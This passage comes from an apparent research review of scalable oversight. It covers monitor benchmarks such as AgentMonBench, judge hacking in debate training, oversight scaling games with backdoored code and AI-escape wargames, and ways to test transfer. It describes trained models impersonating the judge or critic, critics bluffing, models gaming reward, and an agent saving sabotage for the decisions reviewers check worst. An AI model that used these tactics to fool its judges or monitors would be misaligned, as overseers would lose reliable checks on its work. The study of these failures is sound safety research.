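Of the four extra backdoors caught with both aids, one involved several files and three broke rules that applied to the whole program. The ordinary version kept those rules in a separate document, so part of the gain came from moving them next to the code, as Winninger acknowledges. The finding is still useful to anyone designing a codebase, but it is weaker evidence for the value of strict checks.

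Winninger calls the experiment preliminary, and the sample is too small to establish that the aids help. Detecting 10 out of 11 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%, and four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. In an earlier version with eight backdoors and a different prompt, the reviewer caught five in the ordinary codebase and four with both aids.

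The experiment tested tools and coding rules. A weaker model checked a stronger model's work, but the stronger model didn't argue for or against anything, and there was no human reviewer. One advantage of such tools is that an automatic type check gives the same result however persuasive the code's author is.

### How missed errors add up

A benchmark question asks the judge for one verdict, while an agent working for several hours may make hundreds of decisions. Suppose it makes n of them and gets each one wrong with probability p, and suppose a reviewer catches a wrong decision with probability s. A decision leaves an undetected error only if the agent gets it wrong and the reviewer misses it, which has probability p(1 − s). If the decisions are independent, the chance that a whole run has no undetected errors is

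(1 − p(1 − s))ⁿ

If an agent makes an error on 2% of steps (p = 0.02) and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors (s = 0.8), the probability that a 100-step run (n = 100) contains no undetected error is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%. About a third of runs would still contain at least one.

The next table keeps the agent's error rate at 2% and varies the reviewer and the length of the run.

| Share of errors caught | 10 decisions | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
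|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 13% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 80% | 96% | 67% | 2% |
| 95% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

To make 99% of the 100-decision runs free of undetected errors, the reviewer would have to catch about 99.5% of the agent's mistakes. The best judge in the critic experiments described earlier was a Gemini model that checked puzzle solutions after a debate. It caught about 78% of the wrong solutions.

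The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. An agent that misunderstands its task at the start may get dozens of later decisions wrong, while in another run it makes no mistakes. If errors cluster like this, more runs will have no errors than the formula predicts for the same average error rate, but the runs that do have errors will have more of them on average.

Reviewers may also miss the same errors. Suppose a second reviewer also catches 80% of errors. If the two miss errors independently, only 4% get past both, and the chance of a clean 100-decision run rises from 67% to 92%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the chance stays at 67%.

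The assumption could be most harmful in cases of sabotage. In the debate safety case, Buhl and colleagues assume that effective sabotage takes some minimum number of bad actions. With the numbers above, a run has an average of 0.4 undetected errors, and the chance of five or more is only about 0.006%. That would be very reassuring for accidental errors, but an agent that wanted to do harm could save its bad actions for the kinds of decision the reviewer checks worst. The average detection rate would then be a poor guide to its chance of success.

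The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because a bad decision early in a run may cause a test to fail later, giving the reviewer another chance to find it. So s should be the probability of catching an error at any point before it does damage. Later chances don't help if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file.

### Deciding which decisions to check

People would need a lot of time to judge a debate about every decision. A default debate in the study by Kenton and colleagues could run to 900 words. A hundred debates of that length would come to 90,000 words, which takes more than six hours to read at 240 words a minute. A person or an automated system therefore has to choose which decisions deserve attention.

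Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, published a benchmark for this in October 2026. AgentMonBench has 300 software cases in which a model, called the monitor, must find decisions that the user ought to check and point to the evidence for them. It has three parts with 100 cases each:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers delete a few requirements from a task document. The monitor has to notice which behaviours in the code the document no longer covers.
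- In SilentSwap, they make five changes that contradict the document but pass all the project's existing tests. One example replaces exact matching with a looser comparison in a program that scores answers.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision behind it.

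SilentSwap contains 500 changes that alter what a program does without failing a test, so it also shows how much tests can miss.

Sun and colleagues also propose helping the monitor with a program that uses no language model. It sorts the code or log into activities and links the related ones. In a log, for example, it groups the user's request with the agent's actions and report. Each item keeps a reference to its source, so the monitor can look at the original.

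The aid usually helped the eight models find evidence. On SilentSwap, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed lines rose from 0.464 to 0.671, but its score for explaining what the change did stayed at 0.598. The debates over hidden stories also showed a difference between finding the relevant passage and understanding it.

Monitors did worse on longer records. Sun and colleagues divided the FeedbackTrace cases into thirds by length, with medians of about 9,500 tokens for the shortest third and 86,000 for the longest. Three monitors reading the raw record cited the right evidence in an average of 67% of the short cases and 42% of the long ones. The aid raised the average for long cases to 53%. The long cases may also have been harder for other reasons, since they came from different sessions.

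The formula above keeps s fixed, so it is too optimistic if detection gets worse as runs get longer. In an invented example, a drop in the reviewer's detection rate from 80% to 60% would reduce the chance of a clean 100-decision run from 67% to 45%.

Monitors also raised many false alarms. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues used 100 FeedbackTrace sessions, half of which contained a decision worth reporting.

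| Monitor | Decisions caught, raw record | False alarms, raw record | Decisions caught, with the aid | False alarms, with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's 90% detection rate is unimpressive because the model also raised the alarm in 88% of the sessions where nothing needed reporting. GLM-5.3 gained most from the aid but still missed nearly half of the decisions. All the monitors ran with their reasoning turned off or set low, so they might do better at higher settings.

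The researchers also built the aid into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks adapted from real failures. Codex did each task once with the aid and once without. In one task, it had moved data from a validation set into training, which inflated the score. In another, it had given a new method a larger search budget than the method it was meant to beat. Codex reported the main problem in all five tasks with the aid and in none without it. One pair of runs per task is little evidence, but flaws like these make a research agent's conclusions unreliable.

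Another of the five tasks shows why an error rate can be hard to define. The plan was to pick the best threshold for a classifier, but it did not define "best". One threshold raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 but cut recall, the share of true cases found, from 1.00 to 0.33. Without the aid, Codex chose the more accurate threshold without asking. With the aid, it asked, and the user also chose accuracy. Codex's unaided guess was therefore correct, and checking it against an answer key would show no error. But a user screening for a dangerous disease might well have wanted the threshold with higher recall, and an agent that doesn't ask will sometimes guess wrong.

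AgentMonBench measures how hard it is for models to monitor agents and whether organised evidence aids them. It doesn't test debate or sandwiching, or measure how accurate human judges are. This aid resembles the neutral search tool that the story experiments lacked, so researchers could use it to test what debaters add beyond finding the evidence.

### How developers oversee agents now

Oversight experiments usually assume that the judge pays attention. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they use coding agents at work. Most were experienced programmers who used agents daily.

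The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, blocked certain actions, and worked out a plan with the agent. They also divided large jobs into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work, and when they did, they mostly skimmed its log.

Splitting a job into smaller pieces makes each piece easier to review but doesn't reduce the total number of decisions. Ten runs of ten decisions are together as likely to contain an undetected error as one run of a hundred, unless the reviewer catches a larger share of errors in the short runs. That is plausible, because the monitors did much worse on long records.

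The developers oversaw the agents mainly by reviewing the finished code, but how they reviewed it varied a lot. One approved every line, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Others took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan, treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimming summaries for anything odd. METR's results suggest that the assumption about tests is often wrong, at least for code that has to meet a maintainer's standards.

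Developers also trusted agents more on subjects they knew less about. In one example of a skill gap in ordinary work, a developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had read every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is reassuring only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

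Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. The shortcuts also affect what researchers should compare debate with. A judge who reads a whole program carefully is a demanding baseline, but many real supervisors look at the test results and skim the code. Debate might help them more than it would help a careful reviewer, or they might skim the debate as well.

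The interviews show that the task is difficult, but they didn't test a way to handle it. Nobody checked how many errors the developers missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, so their habits may not suit the long runs that safety arguments are about.

### Non-experts steering a software project

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a sandwiching experiment on software. It starts from the problem that a person who can't program may also be unable to say precisely what a program should do. The system breaks a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" into a tree of smaller topics. For each topic, the user chooses between options, ranks them, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The answers shape later questions, and at the end a model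 writes a requirements document for the website.

The researchers had a model write a detailed requirements document for each of 37 real websites, and treated it as what the user wanted. DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert. It had this document but was told to answer as someone without technical knowledge would. Another model then scored the share of the original requirements that appeared in the new document.

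| Model writing the document | Coding agent, no questions | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Structured questions scored best with all three models, but the gain over Claude Code was only about two percentage points. Zhou and colleagues' headline figure is a 54% improvement, the relative gain from 0.359 to 0.554 with Gemini. No single weighting of the scores they report for the document's five parts produces both of these overall scores. Plain averages of the parts give about 0.40 and 0.53, a gain of 31%. The method still seems to help, but probably by less than 54%.

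The design broadly follows sandwiching, but models played both the non-expert and the expert evaluator, and a model wrote the documents used as the standard. The simulated user had a complete list of requirements, whereas most customers have a much less clear idea of what they want. The researchers also hired one real non-expert for ten cases, and the documents again improved as the person answered more questions. This is encouraging, but one person is too few to show how well the method works for people in general.

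The study also tests a different part of supervision from most debate experiments. The user helps decide what the software should do before anyone writes it, and never has to find a fault in finished code. This could prevent some of the unapproved decisions that AgentMonBench tests for, and a precise document would give a later reviewer something to check the code against. But the process would not help the user notice that the finished program opens files from /safedir-private. Zhou and colleagues leave supervising the code itself to future work.

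## What changes when models are trained against the judge

Most of the experiments described so far tested judges on work from models that had not been trained to persuade them. A model trained on a judge's verdicts produces more of whatever the judge accepts, as research agents do when trained for reviewers' approval. The judge then sees a different mix of answers than in the experiment, even if the questions stay the same.

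Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives three kinds of answer. 60% are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of those. 38% are clumsily wrong, and the judge accepts 5% of those. The other 2% are wrong but very convincing, and the judge accepts 95% of those. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After k rounds, the shares are in proportion to

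0.60 × 0.90ᵏ, 0.38 × 0.05ᵏ and 0.02 × 0.95ᵏ

| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepts | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| 2 | 96% | 90% | 87% |
| 50 | 67% | 92% | 62% |
| 100 | 12% | 94% | 15% |

The way the judge evaluates answers doesn't change during training. An experiment run before training would correctly measure the judge's accuracy at 90%, and the first few rounds of training would make the model much better. After that, convincing wrong answers would gradually displace correct ones because the judge rates them slightly higher. This is judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right.

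Now suppose that a critic lowers the judge's acceptance rate for convincing wrong answers from 95% to 85%. After 100 rounds, over 99.9% of answers would be correct. Yet the critic changes only one verdict in 500 on the untrained model, so a test at that stage would barely detect its help. The long-run result depends on whether the judge prefers correct answers to the best wrong ones, and average accuracy before training is weak evidence of that. Real training is more complicated, since models discover new kinds of answer and the critic may be learning too.

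### Debaters trained on QuALITY

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a way to train models through self-play, in which copies of a model compete in a zero-sum game.

Ansh Radhakrishnan described an early attempt in a 2023 progress update from Anthropic. Versions of Claude 2 argued for opposing answers to QuALITY questions without seeing each other's arguments, and a judge that couldn't see the story picked a winner. Training made the debaters more convincing, but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. Training the judge on the correct answers raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7% on 500 held-out questions, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. A developer can't train a judge this way when nobody knows the correct answers.

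*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) kept the judge fixed while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate. The judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with a version that had only imitated earlier debates. Training consultants had no such effect. In an earlier round of this work, though, NYU's Alignment Research Group saw similar gains from comparison procedures without debate's distinctive features.

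The later experiment also showed that the debaters' replies mattered little. Judges were right 77% of the time with debate, 75% when they read two consultants' cases side by side, and 68% with a single consultant. One-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, worked as well as two-turn debates. Trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had before training, which helps a judge who can't read it, so this too is evidence about an information gap rather than a skill gap.

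Trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Their success with the training judge had a correlation of only 0.51 with their success with a different judge, GPT-4o, compared with 0.98 for debaters. The consultants had probably learned what worked on the training judge in particular.

### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a more demanding test at Google DeepMind. The team includes several of the researchers behind the nine-task study of 2024. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model takes the place of the human rater. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition, and the judge could see everything except the debaters' private reasoning. One step of training works as follows:

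1. A model of roughly the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, acting as the generator, writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same model, acting as the critic, reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. This judge never learns during training.
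4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic's is 1 − r. The two always add up to 1, so one can gain only at the other's expense.
5. Training updates the model in both roles.

The baseline leaves out the critic. In a third arrangement, a program checks the generator's final answer against the stored one and rewards the generator directly, which gives a rough ceiling. In the other two, the researchers used stored answers only for measurement. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

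Besides the generator's accuracy, the researchers tracked the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient,

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. A falling score during training indicates judge hacking.

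| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Stored answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. That share is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single run, and moving the ceiling within its 95% interval would put the share anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The researchers calculate that the 2-point gain is fairly secure, but they acknowledge that their calculation overstates its certainty by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent.

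The more important difference came after the peak, when the generator trained without a critic kept gaining reward while its accuracy and the judge's score fell. With a critic, the judge's score stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower than the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions, so the same number of steps put less optimization pressure on the judge. A baseline run slowed by the same amount would show how much this matters. Slower training probably doesn't explain everything, since debate also reached a higher peak.

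By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the baseline's solutions contained text crudely impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A developer who noticed the impersonation could block it, so a well-maintained baseline might do better. But in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward to find some flaw in it, however intelligent that source is.

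Two simpler remedies made matters worse. Asking the generator for short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Asking the judge which of two solutions was better led to faster hacking than showing it one, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. This happened even though a second option helps a judge on a fixed test.

Weakening the judge, by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, let the baseline hack it faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator answer the critic raised accuracy further, nearly to the level of debate with the normal judge. This is encouraging for cases where the judge can't solve the problem alone, although the generator's rebuttals included words in all capitals and accusations against the critic.

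### Critics that hack the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge rated longer critiques as better. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues now consider this kind of judge hacking the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented the collapse, but the critic still nitpicked, and at 150 words it used bold text and emphatic language. A short limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error, which would be a serious drawback in research or code review.

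Wells and others ran a similar experiment at about the same time. The generator's accuracy also rose, but according to Kenton and colleagues, the critic exploited the judge through spurious critiques. In some runs, the critic learned to call the solution correct in its first turn and attack it in its last, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

The generator's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse because training depends on differences in reward between solutions. A judge that accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones rejects most correct solutions, but it still rewards them more often than wrong ones, which pushes the generator towards correct solutions. Once the critic wins almost every time, nearly all solutions get the same reward and the generator has little to learn from. This may be why accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's unrestricted runs.

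Kenton and colleagues think the choice of problems explains much of the difference between the two studies. The model that Wells and others trained was already nearly perfect at solving and critiquing problems from their easier mathematics dataset before training began. Wells and others also limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues suspect was meant to leave it room to improve. The DeepMind study used harder problems and more capable models, and it updated all of the models' parameters.

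Wells and others instead blamed two rules of the game: their critic earned its reward only by getting solutions rejected, and it always spoke last. DeepMind's main experiment used both rules and largely avoided the problem, so they can't be the whole explanation. The word limit seems at least as important as the harder problems, because DeepMind's critics dominated when there was no limit. Nobody has yet run both designs on the same problems with the same limits.

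Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because the developer keeps only the generator's first answer. That argument works for training but not for the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, where debates also check each finished paper during deployment. A critic that had learned to bluff would raise many false alarms there.

The same safety case also requires training to reach an approximate equilibrium. When Kenton and colleagues matched debaters from nearby stages of training against each other, neither side seemed to improve much after about 40% of the run. This shows that play had stabilized, but not that the debaters had found their best strategies. In a separate test, a critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so well, while one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly. Elasky and colleagues found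 that an untrained critic helps only if it classifies solutions better than the judge does, but even a critic that classifies them correctly may fail to convince the judge.

### What sets the pace

If benchmark accuracy predicted how well a judge resists training, developers could choose judges with a cheap test. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school arithmetic against several frozen judges. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less in the end. Judges with similar starting points could still finish far apart:

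| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 27% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% |

In one case, a model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the answer. Training against a judge never clearly improved the models' accuracy, but rewarding the larger of the two models for correct answers did.

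Wang also asked whether hacking depends more on the judge's quality or on how much more capable the model is than the judge, but the data could not separate the two. The study is weak evidence about larger systems. It has one author, an easy task and two to four runs per combination, and Claude Opus 5.5 performed all the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged. DeepMind's result with the weakened judge is at least consistent with Wang's, since the poorer judge failed sooner.

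Arcadia Alignment, a research group, sought similar information in 2026 without training. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, then calculated what would happen if each side picked the one the judge liked best from a smaller sample. On programming problems, when solutions were selected by the judge's opinion alone, the selected solutions were more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Choosing the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made no detectable difference.

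This seems to conflict with DeepMind's finding that critics who did not learn gave no advantage over the baseline. Arcadia used only 28 questions in its main experiments and would probably have missed a small effect. Picking the best of a sample is also a mild form of pressure. A standard measure of how far a procedure moves a model's outputs, the KL divergence, is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

for the best of n samples, or about 1.4 when n is 10. In two of Wang's combinations of model and judge, the models had moved by between 5 and 16 on this scale by the time the judge was moderately fooled. The units are the same, but the tasks differ, so the comparison is only rough.

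Sampling answers to one question also can't reveal a trick that spreads across all questions, as impersonating the judge did. An ordinary model would seldom impersonate the judge in 50 attempts, but training can make a rare behaviour routine if it works on every question.

### When no label reveals the problem

These researchers could all detect judge hacking because they had stored answers. On a research question, a developer would see only the reward, which rises both when the model improves and when it learns to fool the judge. In the DeepMind baseline, a developer with stored answers could have stopped training at the peak, only about two points below debate. Without those answers, the developer could not identify the peak and would probably train past it. The published peak of 72.6% is therefore a generous estimate of the baseline's accuracy on unlabelled work. Stability matters most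 on such work because developers don't need to know when to stop training if accuracy holds steady.

However, the researchers needed labels to learn that accuracy in their version of debate collapsed without a word limit and held up with one. Without labels, a developer working on research proposals might still notice the warning sign of a critic winning nearly every time. But it would be much harder to tell whether a 100-word limit had made the judge reliable or had only produced a balanced contest between two bluffers. The developer would have to assume that a limit chosen on mathematics also works on research.

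The failures probably carry over better than the success. If a model can persuade a judge to accept wrong answers to problems with a single correct number, it can presumably do so on tasks with vaguer standards. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect on subjective tasks. Their judge could also solve most of the problems itself, so it could check both debaters in a way it couldn't on a new research question.

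Hacking the judge may transfer to new problems more easily than skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the model that learned from stored answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while the ability to win over the judge transferred well. They suggest that this is because the judge makes similar mistakes on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. They warn that even a few exploitable tasks in a training set could therefore have an outsized effect on a model's behaviour.

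Mathematics is a harder test than research in one respect. The judge had to rule on the final answer, so when the critic found a flaw in the reasoning, the judge might have to work out the correct answer to see whether the flaw mattered. A reviewer can reject a research paper for a bad control group without knowing the correct result. Debate might do better where the judge can rule on the flaw itself, but the experiment doesn't test this.

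For tasks without labels, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models against a small judge and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. This could catch tricks that work only on the weaker judge, but it would miss errors that both judges share. There is already some sign of that problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues found in 2026 that models trained against reasoning judges on tasks without checkable answers scored well with a stronger judge partly by producing adversarial outputs.

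## How transfer can be tested, and what benchmark results can support

Many tasks are closer to the target work than QuALITY questions but still have answers that researchers can find with some effort. Most tests of transfer use such tasks.

### Predicting a task type left out of the data

Researchers can test transfer in one way using only the kind of experiment they already run. They measure a procedure's benefit on several types of task and write down a rule for where it should help, such as "when the decisive evidence fits in a quotation". They then use the results from all but one type to predict the benefit on the remaining type, and compare the prediction with the measured benefit. Repeating this for each type shows how well the rule works on tasks that were not used to form it.

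A handful of task types can't support a precise prediction. Imagine that debate changes accuracy by +10, +8, +2, 0 and −5 points on five types, measured without error. The average gain is 3 points and the standard deviation is about 6.1. If a sixth type comes from the same population and gains follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for its gain is

3 ± 2.78 × 6.1 × √(1 + 1/5)

or about −16 to +22 points. (The 2.78 allows for estimating the spread from only five values.) Asking more questions of the same five types would not narrow this interval, but a rule that explained the differences between types would. Differences this large are plausible, since *Confirmation bias* notes that researchers have found the benefits of human–AI collaboration to be highly task-dependent.

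Researchers can score a prediction about a type of task they set aside only if that type also has an answer key. A rule that works across stories, exams and puzzles might still fail on tasks without one. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same problem for training, where researchers can't directly measure how well a skill generalises to a task if they can't evaluate performance on it.

### Four oversight games

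In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) directly studied how oversight varies between tasks. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain an opponent called "Houdini". For each game, they fitted lines relating a model's general ability to its skill in each role. They measured general ability with Chatbot Arena ratings, which work like chess ratings, so a player rated 400 points below its opponent should win about 9% of the time.

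They then used the lines to estimate the chance of successfully overseeing a Houdini rated 400 points above the first Guard. The estimate allows for intermediate models, each overseeing the next, and uses the number of steps that gives the highest chance of success.

| Game | What the Guard does | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
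| Mafia | Finds one hidden opponent through group discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Decides whether a program contains a hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's lead comes mostly from how the games are scored. A judge who guesses wins half of all debates, while Engels and colleagues say that random players almost never win the other games. The estimate for debate is less than two points above guessing.

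All four figures are also extrapolations. The models' ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. In backdoor code, even the strongest Houdinis did not clearly succeed more than half the time against the weakest Guards. The 10.0% figure therefore assumes that the fitted lines continue well beyond the data.

The trends across the tested models are more informative. In debate, more capable models were better judges but did not win more often as debaters. In backdoor code, general ability helped Houdini more than the Guard because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because they hid it better.

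These results can't show how much the task itself matters, because the rules of oversight also differ between tasks. Mafia players discuss and vote, the code reviewer has no critic, and a narrator model decides how each wargame ends. The low figure for backdoor code might mean that code is hard to review, or that reviewers need a second model to point out faults. To separate these explanations, researchers could test debate and unaided review on both code and stories, using the same models.

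The comparison within debate is cleaner, because only the questions change. More generally capable judges did better on TruthfulQA, QuALITY and PrOntoQA. The main text describes performance on BoolQ as mostly flat, but the appendix describes similar trends on every dataset. With 20 questions per dataset, the flat result could easily be due to chance. The improvement on the other datasets doesn't show that debate itself became more useful, since a more capable judge would probably get more answers right without debate.

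### Planting errors in real work

Researchers can also take real papers or code, insert errors, and mix the altered items with untouched ones. Reviewers then approve or reject each item, some with the oversight method and some without. Adding a debate condition would turn an existing dataset such as *Tampered ML* into a test of oversight.

Bowkis and colleagues propose an adversarial test in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, helped by agents, tries to catch them. The test would produce a list of the kinds of error that get through and how serious they are. For a safety case concerned with systematic mistakes, such a list is more useful than an accuracy figure.

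Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers find a share s of the planted errors and F real ones, the estimated total of real errors is F/s, assuming that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. For example, if reviewers find 16 of 20 planted errors and 12 real ones, the estimate is 15 real errors, with three still undiscovered. If they actually catch only 40% of the real errors, there are 30, and 18 remain. The trial can't show which catch rate is right, and training a model for reviewers' approval makes the lower one more likely.

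Test results also depend on the share of items with planted faults. The UK AI Security Institute points out in the *Cognitive Science* section of its research agenda that people find it hard to stay attentive when nearly everything they audit is fine. A trial in which half the items are faulty would probably overstate the share of faults reviewers catch in ordinary work. Planting faults in 1% of items would be more realistic, but reviewers would have to read 5,000 items to encounter 50 faults.

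### Waiting for the answer

Researchers could test oversight on questions whose answers will only be known later. A judge could predict whether a finding will replicate, or whether a code change will cause a failure within six months, and researchers could score the prediction once the result is known. These questions can come from real work, and nobody can have memorised the answers.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished after a model's training data ends. This makes the test faster because the answers already exist, but human judges must not have seen them, which may be hard to ensure with specialists. The researchers also suggest testing agents' predictions about sets of correlated events. This would show whether an agent can combine evidence that rests on shared assumptions, a skill needed for the overall safety assessments that worry the researchers.

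If debate raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, one of these tests would need about 290 questions per procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Later events can also mislead, because a vulnerable program looks sound until somebody attacks it, and a replication can fail because of its own mistakes. Some of the most important questions, such as whether a model would sabotage research given a good opportunity, may be answered only after the damage is done.

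### Comparing assisted novices with experts

Researchers can extend sandwiching to harder work by paying experts to assess it. They need at least four scores: novices alone, novices with a model, experts, and the model alone. Without the model-alone score, they can't tell whether the novices improve the model's work or make it worse.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several language models with novices who had only the internet. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered written questions, and 47 with programming experience did longer computing tasks. The study measured how much the models helped novices. It did not measure oversight, but a sandwiching experiment would need the same comparisons.

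With the models, novices' accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The assisted novices beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use language models.

On many tasks, models working alone did better than the people they were assisting, even though 83% of the participants with models tried to verify what the models told them. On one molecular biology test, models scored 0.492 and assisted novices 0.253. In an oversight experiment, a supervisor who did worse than the model alone would make the results worse. Participants were also overconfident. Those with models scored about 45% on average when they said they were completely sure.

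### Testing the real task in a laboratory

Those biology questions were all digital. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices do practical laboratory work. It also measured help to novices rather than oversight, since nobody had to judge whether a more capable system's work was sound. It is relevant here because it tested a real task directly instead of inferring the result from benchmarks.

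Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading models and the internet. The others had only the internet. Participants attempted five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Three of the tasks formed a core series that simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

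Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not significant (P = 0.759). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected the models to more than double the success rate, from 12.0% to 27.0%. They had also greatly underestimated how hard the work was for novices.

The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped, because so few people finished that the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. People with models had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 monitored steps. An analysis that pooled all five tasks after the fact estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Newer models may help more.

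Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks can overstate help to novices because experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. A judge with a skill gap would also have trouble recognising wrong answers. Other obstacles novices face, such as learning to handle cells, have no obvious counterpart in reviewing code.

A trial of debate on long research projects could run into the same statistical problem. If it measures only whether the final verdict on each project is right, a few dozen projects would show very little. Recording which flaws the judge noticed, and at what stage, would provide much more data from the same projects.

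### Auditing the critic and the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose that, before relying on debate, developers run a smaller test of whether it is likely to help. A developer would take a random sample of the target work, pay specialists to label it, and score the critic and the judge separately to see whether the critic does better. The developer would then read transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's objections or just repeats them.

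The audit sample can't be very small. If a critic is right on 85 of 100 items and a judge on 75, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +21 points, which includes zero, when the two scores are treated as independent. Testing both on the same items would narrow the interval if they tend to get the same ones right. Developers would also have to repeat the audit on new work after any training against the judge.

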